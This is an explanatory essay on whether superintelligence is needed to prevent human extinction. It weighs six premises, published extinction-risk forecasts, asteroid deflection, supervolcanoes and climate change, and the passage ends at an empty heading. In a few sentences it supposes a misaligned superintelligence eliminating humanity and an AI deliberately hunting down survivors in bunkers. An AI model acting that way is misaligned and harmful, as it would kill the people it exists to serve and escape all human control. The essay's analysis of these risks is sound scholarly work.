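# Is superintelligence needed to prevent human extinction? The argument and its main objections

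## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some people argue that we should build one, perhaps quickly, because humanity already faces several catastrophic dangers that it cannot handle by itself and that only a superintelligence could remove. These dangers include nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, and technologies that nobody has invented yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, has argued that the order in which humanity makes its dangerous inventions matters, and that superintelligence might do the most good if it came before some of the others. Much of the writing about superintelligence, however, concerns the danger that it might itself wipe out humanity.

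Few people set the argument out in full. It needs six premises:

1. Baseline risk, meaning the existential risk humanity would face each year if nobody ever built superintelligence, is high, or adds up to something high over time.
2. Humans cannot lower that risk enough unaided.
3. A superintelligence could lower it enough.
4. It would in fact do so, because it would have the goals its makers intended and they would put it to this use.
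5. It would arrive in time, before one of the other dangers strikes.
6. The risk of building it is smaller than the risk it removes.

Baseline risk could already be high, or it could be low but last a very long time. Asteroid impact, for example, threatens people for as long as they live on an undefended planet. A risk that lasts as long as some condition does is called a state risk, and its total grows with time. If the chance of catastrophe in each century is a constant r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of one in a thousand per century comes to about 1 percent over ten centuries and 63 percent over a thousand. If people lower r, by learning to deflect asteroids or scrapping most of their warheads, the total may never become alarming.

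A transition risk, also called a step risk, is one that humanity incurs once, while going through a change. The arrival of superintelligence is the standard example. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the prospect of replacing many state risks with this one transition risk. This works only if the superintelligence removes the state risks, as premises 3 and 4 assert.

The word "unaided" in premise 2 is ambiguous. People already have narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the structures of proteins. They may also develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks without far surpassing them. If "unaided" means "without any AI", premise 2 is fairly easy to believe, but it does not show that superintelligence is needed, since weaker systems might be enough. The argument requires the stronger claim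 that humans would fail even with narrow AI and AGI to help them.

Premise 4 combines a technical claim with a political one. The technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The political problem is what those people intend, since the premise would still be false if a government that wanted better weapons controlled a perfectly aligned system. Some people hope to rely on containment instead, which means limiting what a system can reach or do, for example by letting it only answer questions. A contained system might be useful before anyone fully trusts it, but humans would have to carry out its advice, and premise 2 is that humans do this kind of thing badly.

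### Helpful, necessary, urgent

"Superintelligence would help", "superintelligence is needed" and "superintelligence should come soon" are different claims, each stronger than the one before, and people often confuse them. The first requires only a weak form of premises 3 and 4, that a well-behaved system would lower some of the risks by some amount. Hardly anyone denies this. The second also requires premises 1 and 2, and it fails if narrow AI, treaties, vaccines and telescopes can reduce the risks enough.

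Acceleration means deliberately bringing forward the date at which someone builds superintelligence. The case for it requires all six premises and a seventh, that building superintelligence earlier is better than building it later. Premise 6 compares building it only with never building it. A person could accept all six premises and still want to wait thirty years, because they think alignment research would make the transition much safer in that time and that the added safety would justify thirty years of baseline risk.

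### Extinction and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would count, even if millions of people survived. A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. The Black Death was a disaster of roughly this scale in the regions it struck, and their populations grew back.

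Many of the dangers that people cite in favour of superintelligence are much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war ends humanity in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand, and gives climate change the same figure. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) points out that he does not dismiss the possibility that either could kill billions, which is probably far more likely than extinction or irreversible collapse.

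How much the distinction between extinction and lesser catastrophes matters depends partly on ethics. On the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by what it does to people who already exist, a disaster that kills half of humanity is very roughly half as bad as one that kills everybody. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, so extinction is far worse than any disaster with survivors because it prevents all later generations from existing. Somebody who holds the person-affecting view can therefore cite a catastrophe with survivors as a strong reason to want superintelligence, but not as a reason to think that humanity will die out without it.

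### Who makes the argument

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast have said about the risks of AI. They used language models to break the guests' statements in the transcripts of episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026) into "reasoning chains". A chain is a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including unstated premises that the reasoning requires. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source text and produced a final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains. They found nothing invented, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. The models then grouped the chains that relied on the same causal mechanism.

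The corpus contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. On the optimistic side, the appendix lists a mechanism called "Superintelligent AI solves existential threats for humanity", with six chains from five speakers. The mechanism has four steps: humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and other sources; superintelligent or advanced AI could identify and neutralise them; AI can extend human intelligence to problems now beyond its reach; and AI is therefore more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. These steps cover premises 1 and 3 and touch on 2, and their conclusion is close to 6. They leave out timing and assume alignment.

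Six chains is a small number compared with the fourteen, from twelve speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. One guest argued that narrow AI, which people can verify and control, could solve the most valuable problems without superintelligence. This amounts to rejecting the demanding reading of premise 2. The guests of a single podcast are not a representative sample, so the count shows that people make the argument in public but is very little evidence of how widely others believe it.

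Koçak and colleagues also looked for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. On existential risk, 40 percent of these were about what causes what, 26 percent about forecasts, and only 11 percent about values. This fits the argument, because premises 2 to 6 are all claims about causes or the future, and two people who care equally about human survival can disagree on every one of them.

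Jon Radoff makes the case at greater length in his blog post *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2023). He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to work on AI more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He argues that humanity faces greater existential risk if it does not pursue advanced AI than if it does, and he goes through the dangers in turn.

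He suggests that AI could help prevent nuclear war by sifting public information for signs of weapons activity and helping negotiators find common ground. He cites a Meta system that in 2022 played Diplomacy, a board game of bargaining and betrayal, better than humans. AI could help fight pandemics by catching outbreaks early in everyday data (complaints about lost smell in Amazon reviews tracked the spread of Covid-19) and by speeding up the design of drugs and vaccines, as AlphaFold does by predicting protein structures. It could also help detect engineered pathogens and prevent laboratory leaks. For climate change, he lists better climate models, better batteries and more efficient energy networks, and notes that DeepMind cut the cost of cooling its data centres by 40 percent. NASA already uses machine learning to find dangerous asteroids. The world has only about 2,000 volcanologists,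 and AI could multiply their efforts, perhaps even in schemes to draw heat out of the magma beneath a supervolcano. For gamma-ray bursts and other cosmic events, he claims only that AI would help people learn more.

Nearly all of these are jobs for narrow AI, and systems for several of them were already in use when he wrote. The list is good support for the claim that AI would help, but it gives no reason to think that humanity needs a superintelligence. Radoff refers to "advanced" AI throughout. His thesis compares the risks with AI and without it, but he says he will not focus on the open letter's safety concerns, so he mainly covers the risks without AI.

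People who want to stop the development of superintelligence often largely accept premise 1 but dispute premises 4 and 6. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which campaigns against superintelligence, describes nuclear war and bioterrorism as real threats too. It argues that superintelligence is the most pressing threat because companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable, whereas nobody is investing tens of billions of dollars in creating superviruses.

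### Estimates of the risks

The best-known estimates of the quantities in premises 1 and 6 come from Ord's book and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies methods of prediction, held the tournament in 2022 and reported the results in 2023. Hadshar compared the two sets of estimates in a post written with the institute. The tournament figures below are medians for the year 2100, while Ord's figures run to 2120.

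| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Experts: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% | 0.55% | 8% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – | – | – |
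| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% | – | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9% | 6% | 20% |

The columns measure different things. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Ord's existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it includes unrecoverable collapse. His total also covers unforeseen dangers, which is one reason it exceeds the sum of his rows.

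Ord's numbers are personal judgements. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, he starts from an initial impression of how large a risk is and adjusts it in light of the scientific evidence. He does this because treating a risk as negligible until science proves otherwise could badly understate new dangers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are neither objective nor precise and are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

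The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 cannot yet be checked, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the others will forecast and score better the closer they come. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders feared that open discussion might spread dangerous information.

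Forecasters disagreed even on the first step of a forecast, which is finding out how often such events have happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk describes participants who put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon and got one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that choices like these could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

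The experts' median forecast of extinction from all causes was six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction through AI was about eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument did not materially change either group's forecasts. Individual answers varied much more than the medians suggest. Calculated from the annual rates in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the lowest non-zero forecast of extinction by 2100 was about one in 100 billion. Five percent of the non-zero forecasts were at or below about one in 100,000.

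Some of this variation may have little to do with beliefs about the world. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites the institute's survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates of the probability of extinction about a millionfold. Experts and superforecasters are probably less swayed by the format, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much. The choice of experts also matters. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

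Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) adds that the two groups agreed fairly well where historical data existed, as on global warming, and disagreed about things that have never happened. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, and one participant he quotes noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction through AI from 33 percent only to between 20 and 25 percent.

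Later evidence has not shown whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Success over three years also may not carry over to eighty. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* concludes that none of the available aggregated forecasts looks reliable, partly because there are no good data on long-range forecasting.

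The estimates are too rough to settle premise 1, but they show some relevant patterns. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about fifty times as likely as extinction through nuclear weapons. The ratio of catastrophe to extinction is more than five hundred for natural pathogens and less than six for AI. Alexander suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt them down. Someone who cites nuclear war and natural plagues as reasons to want superintelligence to prevent extinction is citing dangers that these forecasters thought very unlikely to cause it.

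None of the figures measures baseline risk directly. The forecasters were describing the future they expected, in which people may well build advanced AI and AI may raise or lower the other risks. Removing AI risk from the totals gives a crude approximation. Ord's one in six then falls to about 7 percent, if the risks are independent. The superforecasters' medians for the other dangers in the table add up to only about 0.09 percent, although their separate estimate of 1 percent for all causes could include dangers that the table does not list.

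In both sets of numbers, AI is the largest single danger of extinction. The AI row probably understates the risk of building superintelligence, because it includes futures in which nobody builds it. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked superforecasters in a follow-up survey to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. On Ord's figures, AI carries more risk over the next century (10 percent) than all the dangers a superintelligence might remove combined (about 7 percent). A defender of the argument can reply that the baseline risk continues after 2120, while the risk of building superintelligence comes only once. The strength of that reply depends on which of the other dangers would persist for centuries, and on how far people could reduce them in the meantime with the tools they have.

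## Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards

Asteroids, exploding stars and supervolcanoes (volcanoes that can eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material in one eruption) are the clearest examples of state risks. The claim that baseline risk builds up over the centuries should therefore be easiest to defend here. The evidence is also better than for most other dangers, because humans have lived with these hazards for hundreds of thousands of years.

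### What human survival implies about the yearly risk

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, since it has never happened. Adding up the known hazards would leave out the unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by asking how long humans have already survived. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The probability that a species lasts at least t years is then

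P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the species' total lifespan. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature wiped out species like ours at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year (μ = 0.000069), then μt would be 13.8, and the chance of lasting this long would be e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider it nearly certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be one in ten, so they hold this stricter bound with only modest confidence. Both calculations give the chance of surviving at a given rate, which is not the same as the chance that the rate is that high.

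If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound tightens to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimate for natural risks in *The Precipice* is just below this, at about 1 in 10,000 a century. The longer record is more open to dispute, because a genus can survive while species in it die out, as *Homo habilis* did after some 700,000 years. But the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps, and the corrected figure implies a similar rate of roughly one in a million a year.

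One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If it takes a species 200,000 years to produce scientists, then any scientists will look back on 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous their planet is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. In the simplest, the ability to do science appears by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for this bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, no matter how low that rate is. This is because the few species that reached science on a very dangerous planet would have done so unusually fast. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the survivors would find their species was only about 1,000 years old.

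The bias is severe only if an early start is almost impossible, for example because science always takes 195,000 years of preparation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing therefore seems to have depended a good deal on chance.

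The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and modern conditions can make a natural event worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. A solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 could destroy satellites and electrical equipment that people have come to depend on. In such cases, most of the added danger comes from human technology and politics.

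### Asteroids

People have already used telescopes to reduce the danger from asteroids. Astronomers photograph the sky repeatedly, pick out the points of light that move, and calculate their orbits. Nearly all the asteroids they find turn out to be on course to miss Earth, and for the rest they may have decades of warning.

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide and had an estimated 50 left to find, so the catalogue was about 95 percent complete. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 88 percent. An asteroid of this size could cause a global catastrophe, and one hits Earth every 100,000 to one million years, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). Extinction would probably require a larger asteroid. Snyder-Beattie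 and colleagues put the threshold at around five kilometres, and asteroids that large hit Earth about once every six million years. Since larger asteroids are easier to see, most of the estimated 50 still to be found are probably close to one kilometre wide.

The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids. NASA counted 11,373 asteroids wider than 140 metres and estimated that about 14,000 more were still undiscovered. An asteroid of this size can devastate a region or even much of a continent. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that one hits Earth about every 11,000 years, though earlier estimates range from once in 2,000 years to once in 100,000.

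Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by the end of 2020. NASA has said that finishing this catalogue would remove 99 percent of the risk to people from unforeseen asteroid impacts. The agency missed the deadline by a wide margin, but it is building a space telescope for the job, NEO Surveyor, which it plans to launch in September 2027. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains that the telescope will detect dark asteroids by their heat and can search closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. Comets will remain a problem because they move faster and often arrive from the outer Solar System with little warning.

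In September 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circled a larger one, Didymos, every 11 hours and 55 minutes. Thomas, Naidu, Scheirich and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that the collision shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, give or take one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened it by about 7 minutes. Most of the push came from debris that flew out of the crater and drove the asteroid the other way.

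The change in speed was still tiny, about 2.7 millimetres per second (Lea, 2026, *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*). At that speed an asteroid drifts about 85 kilometres a year from where it would have been. A push along the direction of travel makes the gap grow roughly three times as fast, but shifting the asteroid by the radius of the Earth would still take about 25 years. The method therefore depends on early warning. It also works poorly on asteroids large enough to cause extinction. A five-kilometre-wide asteroid has some 30,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, and deflecting it would require a much more powerful method, such as a nuclear explosion, which nobody has tried on an asteroid.

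The European Space Agency's Hera probe reached Didymos in November 2026 to inspect the damage. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that Hera's images show a stadium-sized crater, a flattened side, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders orbiting the pair. Researchers also want to determine the mass of Dimorphos. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026), knowing the mass will help them predict how other asteroids would respond to a collision.

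The asteroid warning system had a serious test in 2025. On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 53 to 67 metres wide. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 percent. The International Asteroid Warning Network then sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate reached 3.1 percent in February 2025 before falling to nearly zero.

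Impact estimates often rise before they fall, according to Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026). Early observations narrow an asteroid's future position only to a long strip of space, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that Earth occupies. Further observations shorten the strip, so Earth takes up more of it, until the strip no longer includes Earth. For 2024 YR4, the strip still included the Moon, and the chance of a lunar impact rose to 4.3 percent. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in February 2026, when no other telescope could, and NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact too, expecting the asteroid to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon. The new orbit also rules out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations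 Show* (2026).

If the asteroid had been on course for Earth, no spacecraft would have been ready. Humanity currently has no way to deflect asteroids it has yet to find, according to officials cited in the Washington Times (2026). But governments could pay for more telescopes and a few standby spacecraft without any advance in AI. Premise 2, that humans cannot lower the risk enough unaided, therefore looks false for this hazard, except perhaps for large comets.

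### Supervolcanoes and exploding stars

Supervolcanoes support the argument better, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Their frequency is also uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate of once every 1.1 million years and a newer one of once every 17,000. The newer estimate implies a chance of about 0.6 percent per century, far higher than the chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid. It also implies that *Homo sapiens* has already survived about a dozen such eruptions, so a typical one is unlikely to wipe us out.

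The most severe eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humans, but archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter. Those records average over decades, so they could have missed a short disaster with a quick recovery. However, most other great apes do not seem to have suffered a population crash at the time. The volcanic events that scientists link to mass extinctions are flood basalts, far larger outpourings of lava that occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

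Volcanologists look for small earthquakes, swelling ground and escaping gas, which suggest that magma is moving. These signs allowed the authorities to evacuate tens of thousands of people before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991. But no supervolcano has had an eruption of the largest kind since scientific records began, so nobody knows what the warning signs would look like or how early they would appear.

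Preventing an eruption is even more speculative. Radoff's *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* mentions a 2018 report that identified 64 possible interventions, including geothermal plants that would cool the magma while generating electricity. But heat takes roughly 30,000 years to spread through a kilometre of solid rock, so engineers would have to drill a huge number of wells and circulate water through them for a very long time, without destabilising the volcano.

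Radoff suggests that AI could search geological records and ice cores for patterns that help predict eruptions, and could help plan evacuations and supply distribution. This might be useful, but Radoff counts only about 20 supervolcanoes, and Yellowstone erupts once every 600,000 to 800,000 years, so even a very intelligent analyst would have few examples to learn from. A superintelligence might invent a way to cool magma or relieve its pressure that no human engineer would think of. That makes premise 3 more plausible for supervolcanoes than premise 2 is for asteroids, although any such method would have to move an enormous amount of heat or rock.

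People could also prepare to live through an eruption. Much of the danger comes from the sulphur it throws into the upper atmosphere, which dims sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. Food reserves and crops that tolerate cold would save many lives. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, to end the species. A supervolcano could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but it would be unlikely to cause extinction.

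Exploding stars are much rarer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of one dangerous supernova every 100 million years and one dangerous gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a distant star, every 170 million. Humans have no defence against either at close range. A superintelligence might help by making it possible to settle planets around other stars, but humanity has a great deal of time to learn how to do this.

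### Certain in the long run

The best argument that humanity needs superintelligence to survive natural hazards concerns the very distant future. Even a tiny yearly risk adds up to near certainty if it never falls. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of extinction passes 50 percent after about 600,000 years and 99 percent after about four million. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has cited this eventual extinction to defend pursuing superintelligence. Even if people dealt with every asteroid and volcano, the slowly brightening Sun would still make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Anyone who takes the impersonal view, and so cares about the people who might live in that time, has a reason to want a permanent solution.

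But extinction is certain only if the rate stays constant or falls too slowly. If it starts at 1 in 870,000 a year and halves every thousand years as people improve their defences, the total risk over the whole future is less than 0.2 percent. Progress might not be so steady, but the argument holds only if humans without superintelligence would fail to make enough of it, even with far longer than recorded history to try.

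Natural hazards give almost no reason to hurry to build superintelligence. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the risk of natural extinction over a thirty-year delay is about 1 in 29,000. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, a rate that human survival almost rules out, the risk is about 0.2 percent. If natural extinction were the only other danger, building superintelligence thirty years sooner would be worthwhile only if rushing added less to the risk of the transition than the natural risk avoided. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimates that a one-year delay carries a natural risk of 0.0001 percent, and guesses that a year of alignment research would cut the risk from AI by about 1 percent.

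On the person-affecting view, disasters with survivors matter more, and the case for speed is a little stronger. If supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years on average, the chance of an eruption in the next thirty years is about 0.2 percent, and it might kill a large share of the people now alive. Governments could start storing food for such an eruption now, and the same stores would help after a large asteroid impact.

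## Climate change

Unlike asteroids and supervolcanoes, climate change is already happening, and people are causing it. They also know broadly how to stop it, by no longer adding carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases to the air. Progress has been slow, and some prominent people in the technology industry expect AI to solve the problem that governments have failed to solve.

### The promises of Schmidt and Altman

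In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a conference that AI would need so much energy that conservation could not make up for it. Business Insider reports that when the presenters asked whether the world could meet those needs without disregarding its conservation goals, Schmidt replied that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". According to ITPro, he expected companies to become more efficient to avoid large power bills.

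Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. The technology blog Disconnect adds that he funds the think tank behind the event. We cannot tell from his interests whether the bet is a good one. A more serious difficulty is that he blames a lack of organisation but proposes a technology as the remedy. The bet will succeed only if AI helps people organise or makes organisation less necessary. He was also talking about AI in general, so his remark is weaker than the claim that humanity needs superintelligence.

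Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closer to that claim in an essay of September 2024. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, quotes his suggestion that superintelligence might arrive within that time. Three thousand days from the essay would be December 2032. The technology writer Siegler reproduces a passage in which Altman lists "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics among the triumphs that will come step by step and eventually seem ordinary. Altman expects them to follow from "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy".

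Energy accounts for about three quarters of human greenhouse gas emissions, so a world with abundant clean energy would already have solved most of the problem. Altman's promise therefore depends on how intelligence would produce that energy and get people to use it instead of coal, oil and gas. Temple (2024) replied in MIT Technology Review that nobody is in a position to make such a promise, and that technological breakthroughs alone cannot stop global warming.

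### Could warming cause extinction?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand, publishes yearly projections based on current trends. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that the 2026 edition projects about 2.5°C of warming by 2100 if governments carry out the policies they have firmly developed, and about 2.9°C if they stop at the policies already in force. Evans (2026), who covered the same edition for the climate news site Carbon Brief, adds that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. Warming continues after a peak until net emissions fall to around zero, because it depends on the total CO2 that people have emitted.

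These projections are central estimates, and the climate could be more sensitive to CO2 than assumed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a 90 percent range of 2 to 5°C. At the top of that range, the IEA's projected warming of 2.5°C would become about 4°C. Warming of that size would be a disaster for a great many people. The IPCC expects more deaths from heat, hunger and disease as temperatures rise, but it does not forecast human extinction.

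Heat alone is unlikely to kill everyone. People die within hours when heat and humidity are so high that sweating no longer cools the body. Under extreme warming, large parts of the tropics could reach that point for some of the year, but cooler regions would remain. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas and some highlands would never have a day that hot and humid. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away, would kill everyone, but most climate scientists think that people could not cause one by burning fossil fuels. Warming could more plausibly kill very large numbers of people through harvest failures, but to cause extinction, these would have to leave no survivors anywhere, even in places where warming had made farming easier.

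Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, and several other researchers have argued that science has neglected the worst climate scenarios. Much research has looked at warming of 1.5 or 2°C, partly because governments chose those figures as targets. Studies also tend to examine one kind of harm at a time, but a real catastrophe might combine failed harvests, mass migration and war between nuclear powers.

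This is a good reason to be unsure of any estimate, including Ord's figure of one in a thousand for existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century, but it does not show that the true figure is high. The most plausible routes from warming to extinction involve another danger, such as a nuclear war caused partly by hunger. Climate change therefore gives premise 1 some indirect support by making other risks worse. Its direct effects are much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction.

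### What stands in the way

Engineers still lack cheap ways to do several things, and more intelligence could clearly help find them. For example, batteries can store solar power from day to night, but storing enough for several dark and windless weeks is expensive. A system that could search through millions of possible materials might find a much cheaper battery. People already use narrow AI for this kind of search.

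Cement is harder to clean up because its makers heat limestone (CaCO3) until it splits into lime (CaO) and CO2. This reaction produces more than half of cement's CO2, which would remain even if the heat were clean. Cement makers therefore need either a different recipe or a way to capture the gas. Most steelmakers have a similar problem because they use carbon to strip the oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job but costs more. A superintelligence might find better recipes, but companies would still have to test the new materials and rebuild their plants.

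Thermodynamics limits how efficient carbon removal can be. Because CO2 makes up only about 0.04 percent of the air, separating a tonne of it takes at least roughly 120 kilowatt-hours. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, and a perfect machine would need about 4,800 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) to remove that much. This is about 15 percent of the electricity the world generated in 2025, which was 32,402 TWh according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. Existing machines use more than ten times the minimum energy, much of it as heat. A superintelligence could close much of this gap, but it could not design a machine that uses less than the minimum.

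Other obstacles have little to do with missing inventions. UA.News' *Demand for cooling buildings surpasses heating demand for first time* cites an IEA estimate that the world needs at least 25 million kilometres of new power lines over the next decade, and that another 15 million kilometres need upgrading or replacement. Solar and wind projects usually take one to five years to complete, but transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Permits, objections and land purchases take up much of that time. AI can help operators push more power through existing lines and could write permit applications quickly, but it would not make landowners want pylons on their land.

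Money is also short. Down To Earth reports that investment in electrification (replacing fuels with electricity in cars, heating and industry) would have to average about $800 billion a year by 2035 to stay on the IEA's path to net zero emissions. That is nearly three times the recent average. Better technology would reduce the cost, but poor countries would still pay high interest rates as long as lenders thought them risky.

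Limiting climate change also depends on agreement between states. At COP31, the UN climate conference held in Turkey in November 2026, the hosts promoted a goal of raising electricity's share of final energy use from 23 percent to 35 percent by 2035. Evans reports that the conference failed to adopt it. India had not endorsed the pledge and stressed fairness and financial support. The dispute was largely about who should pay, and states can disagree about that even when they understand each other perfectly.

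*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, mainly argues that we have too little reason to expect a superintelligence that can solve major human problems soon. It also argues that problems like climate change seem intractable partly because solving them would require many parties to break their habit of following their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and arrive in time. Such a solution might not exist, in which case no amount of intelligence could find it.

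A defender could answer that a superintelligence would be an extraordinary negotiator. It might find trades that diplomats had missed, or design a treaty that no country would gain by breaking. This is possible, and it would help most where mistrust prevents a deal that both sides want, and less where one side prefers to keep its money. A superintelligence with authority over governments could order them to make the payments and build the power lines, but giving it that authority would be a far bigger step than accepting its advice.

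Physical obstacles are slowing even the AI industry. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that some American developers are building their own gas power stations instead, but face a shortage of turbines. These companies have enormous budgets and the best AI systems in the world, and they are still waiting for grid connections. This suggests that ideas are not the scarcest resource in expanding the power supply, though it doesn't prove anything about the limits of superintelligence, which would be far more capable than today's systems.

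### Emissions that AI causes and prevents

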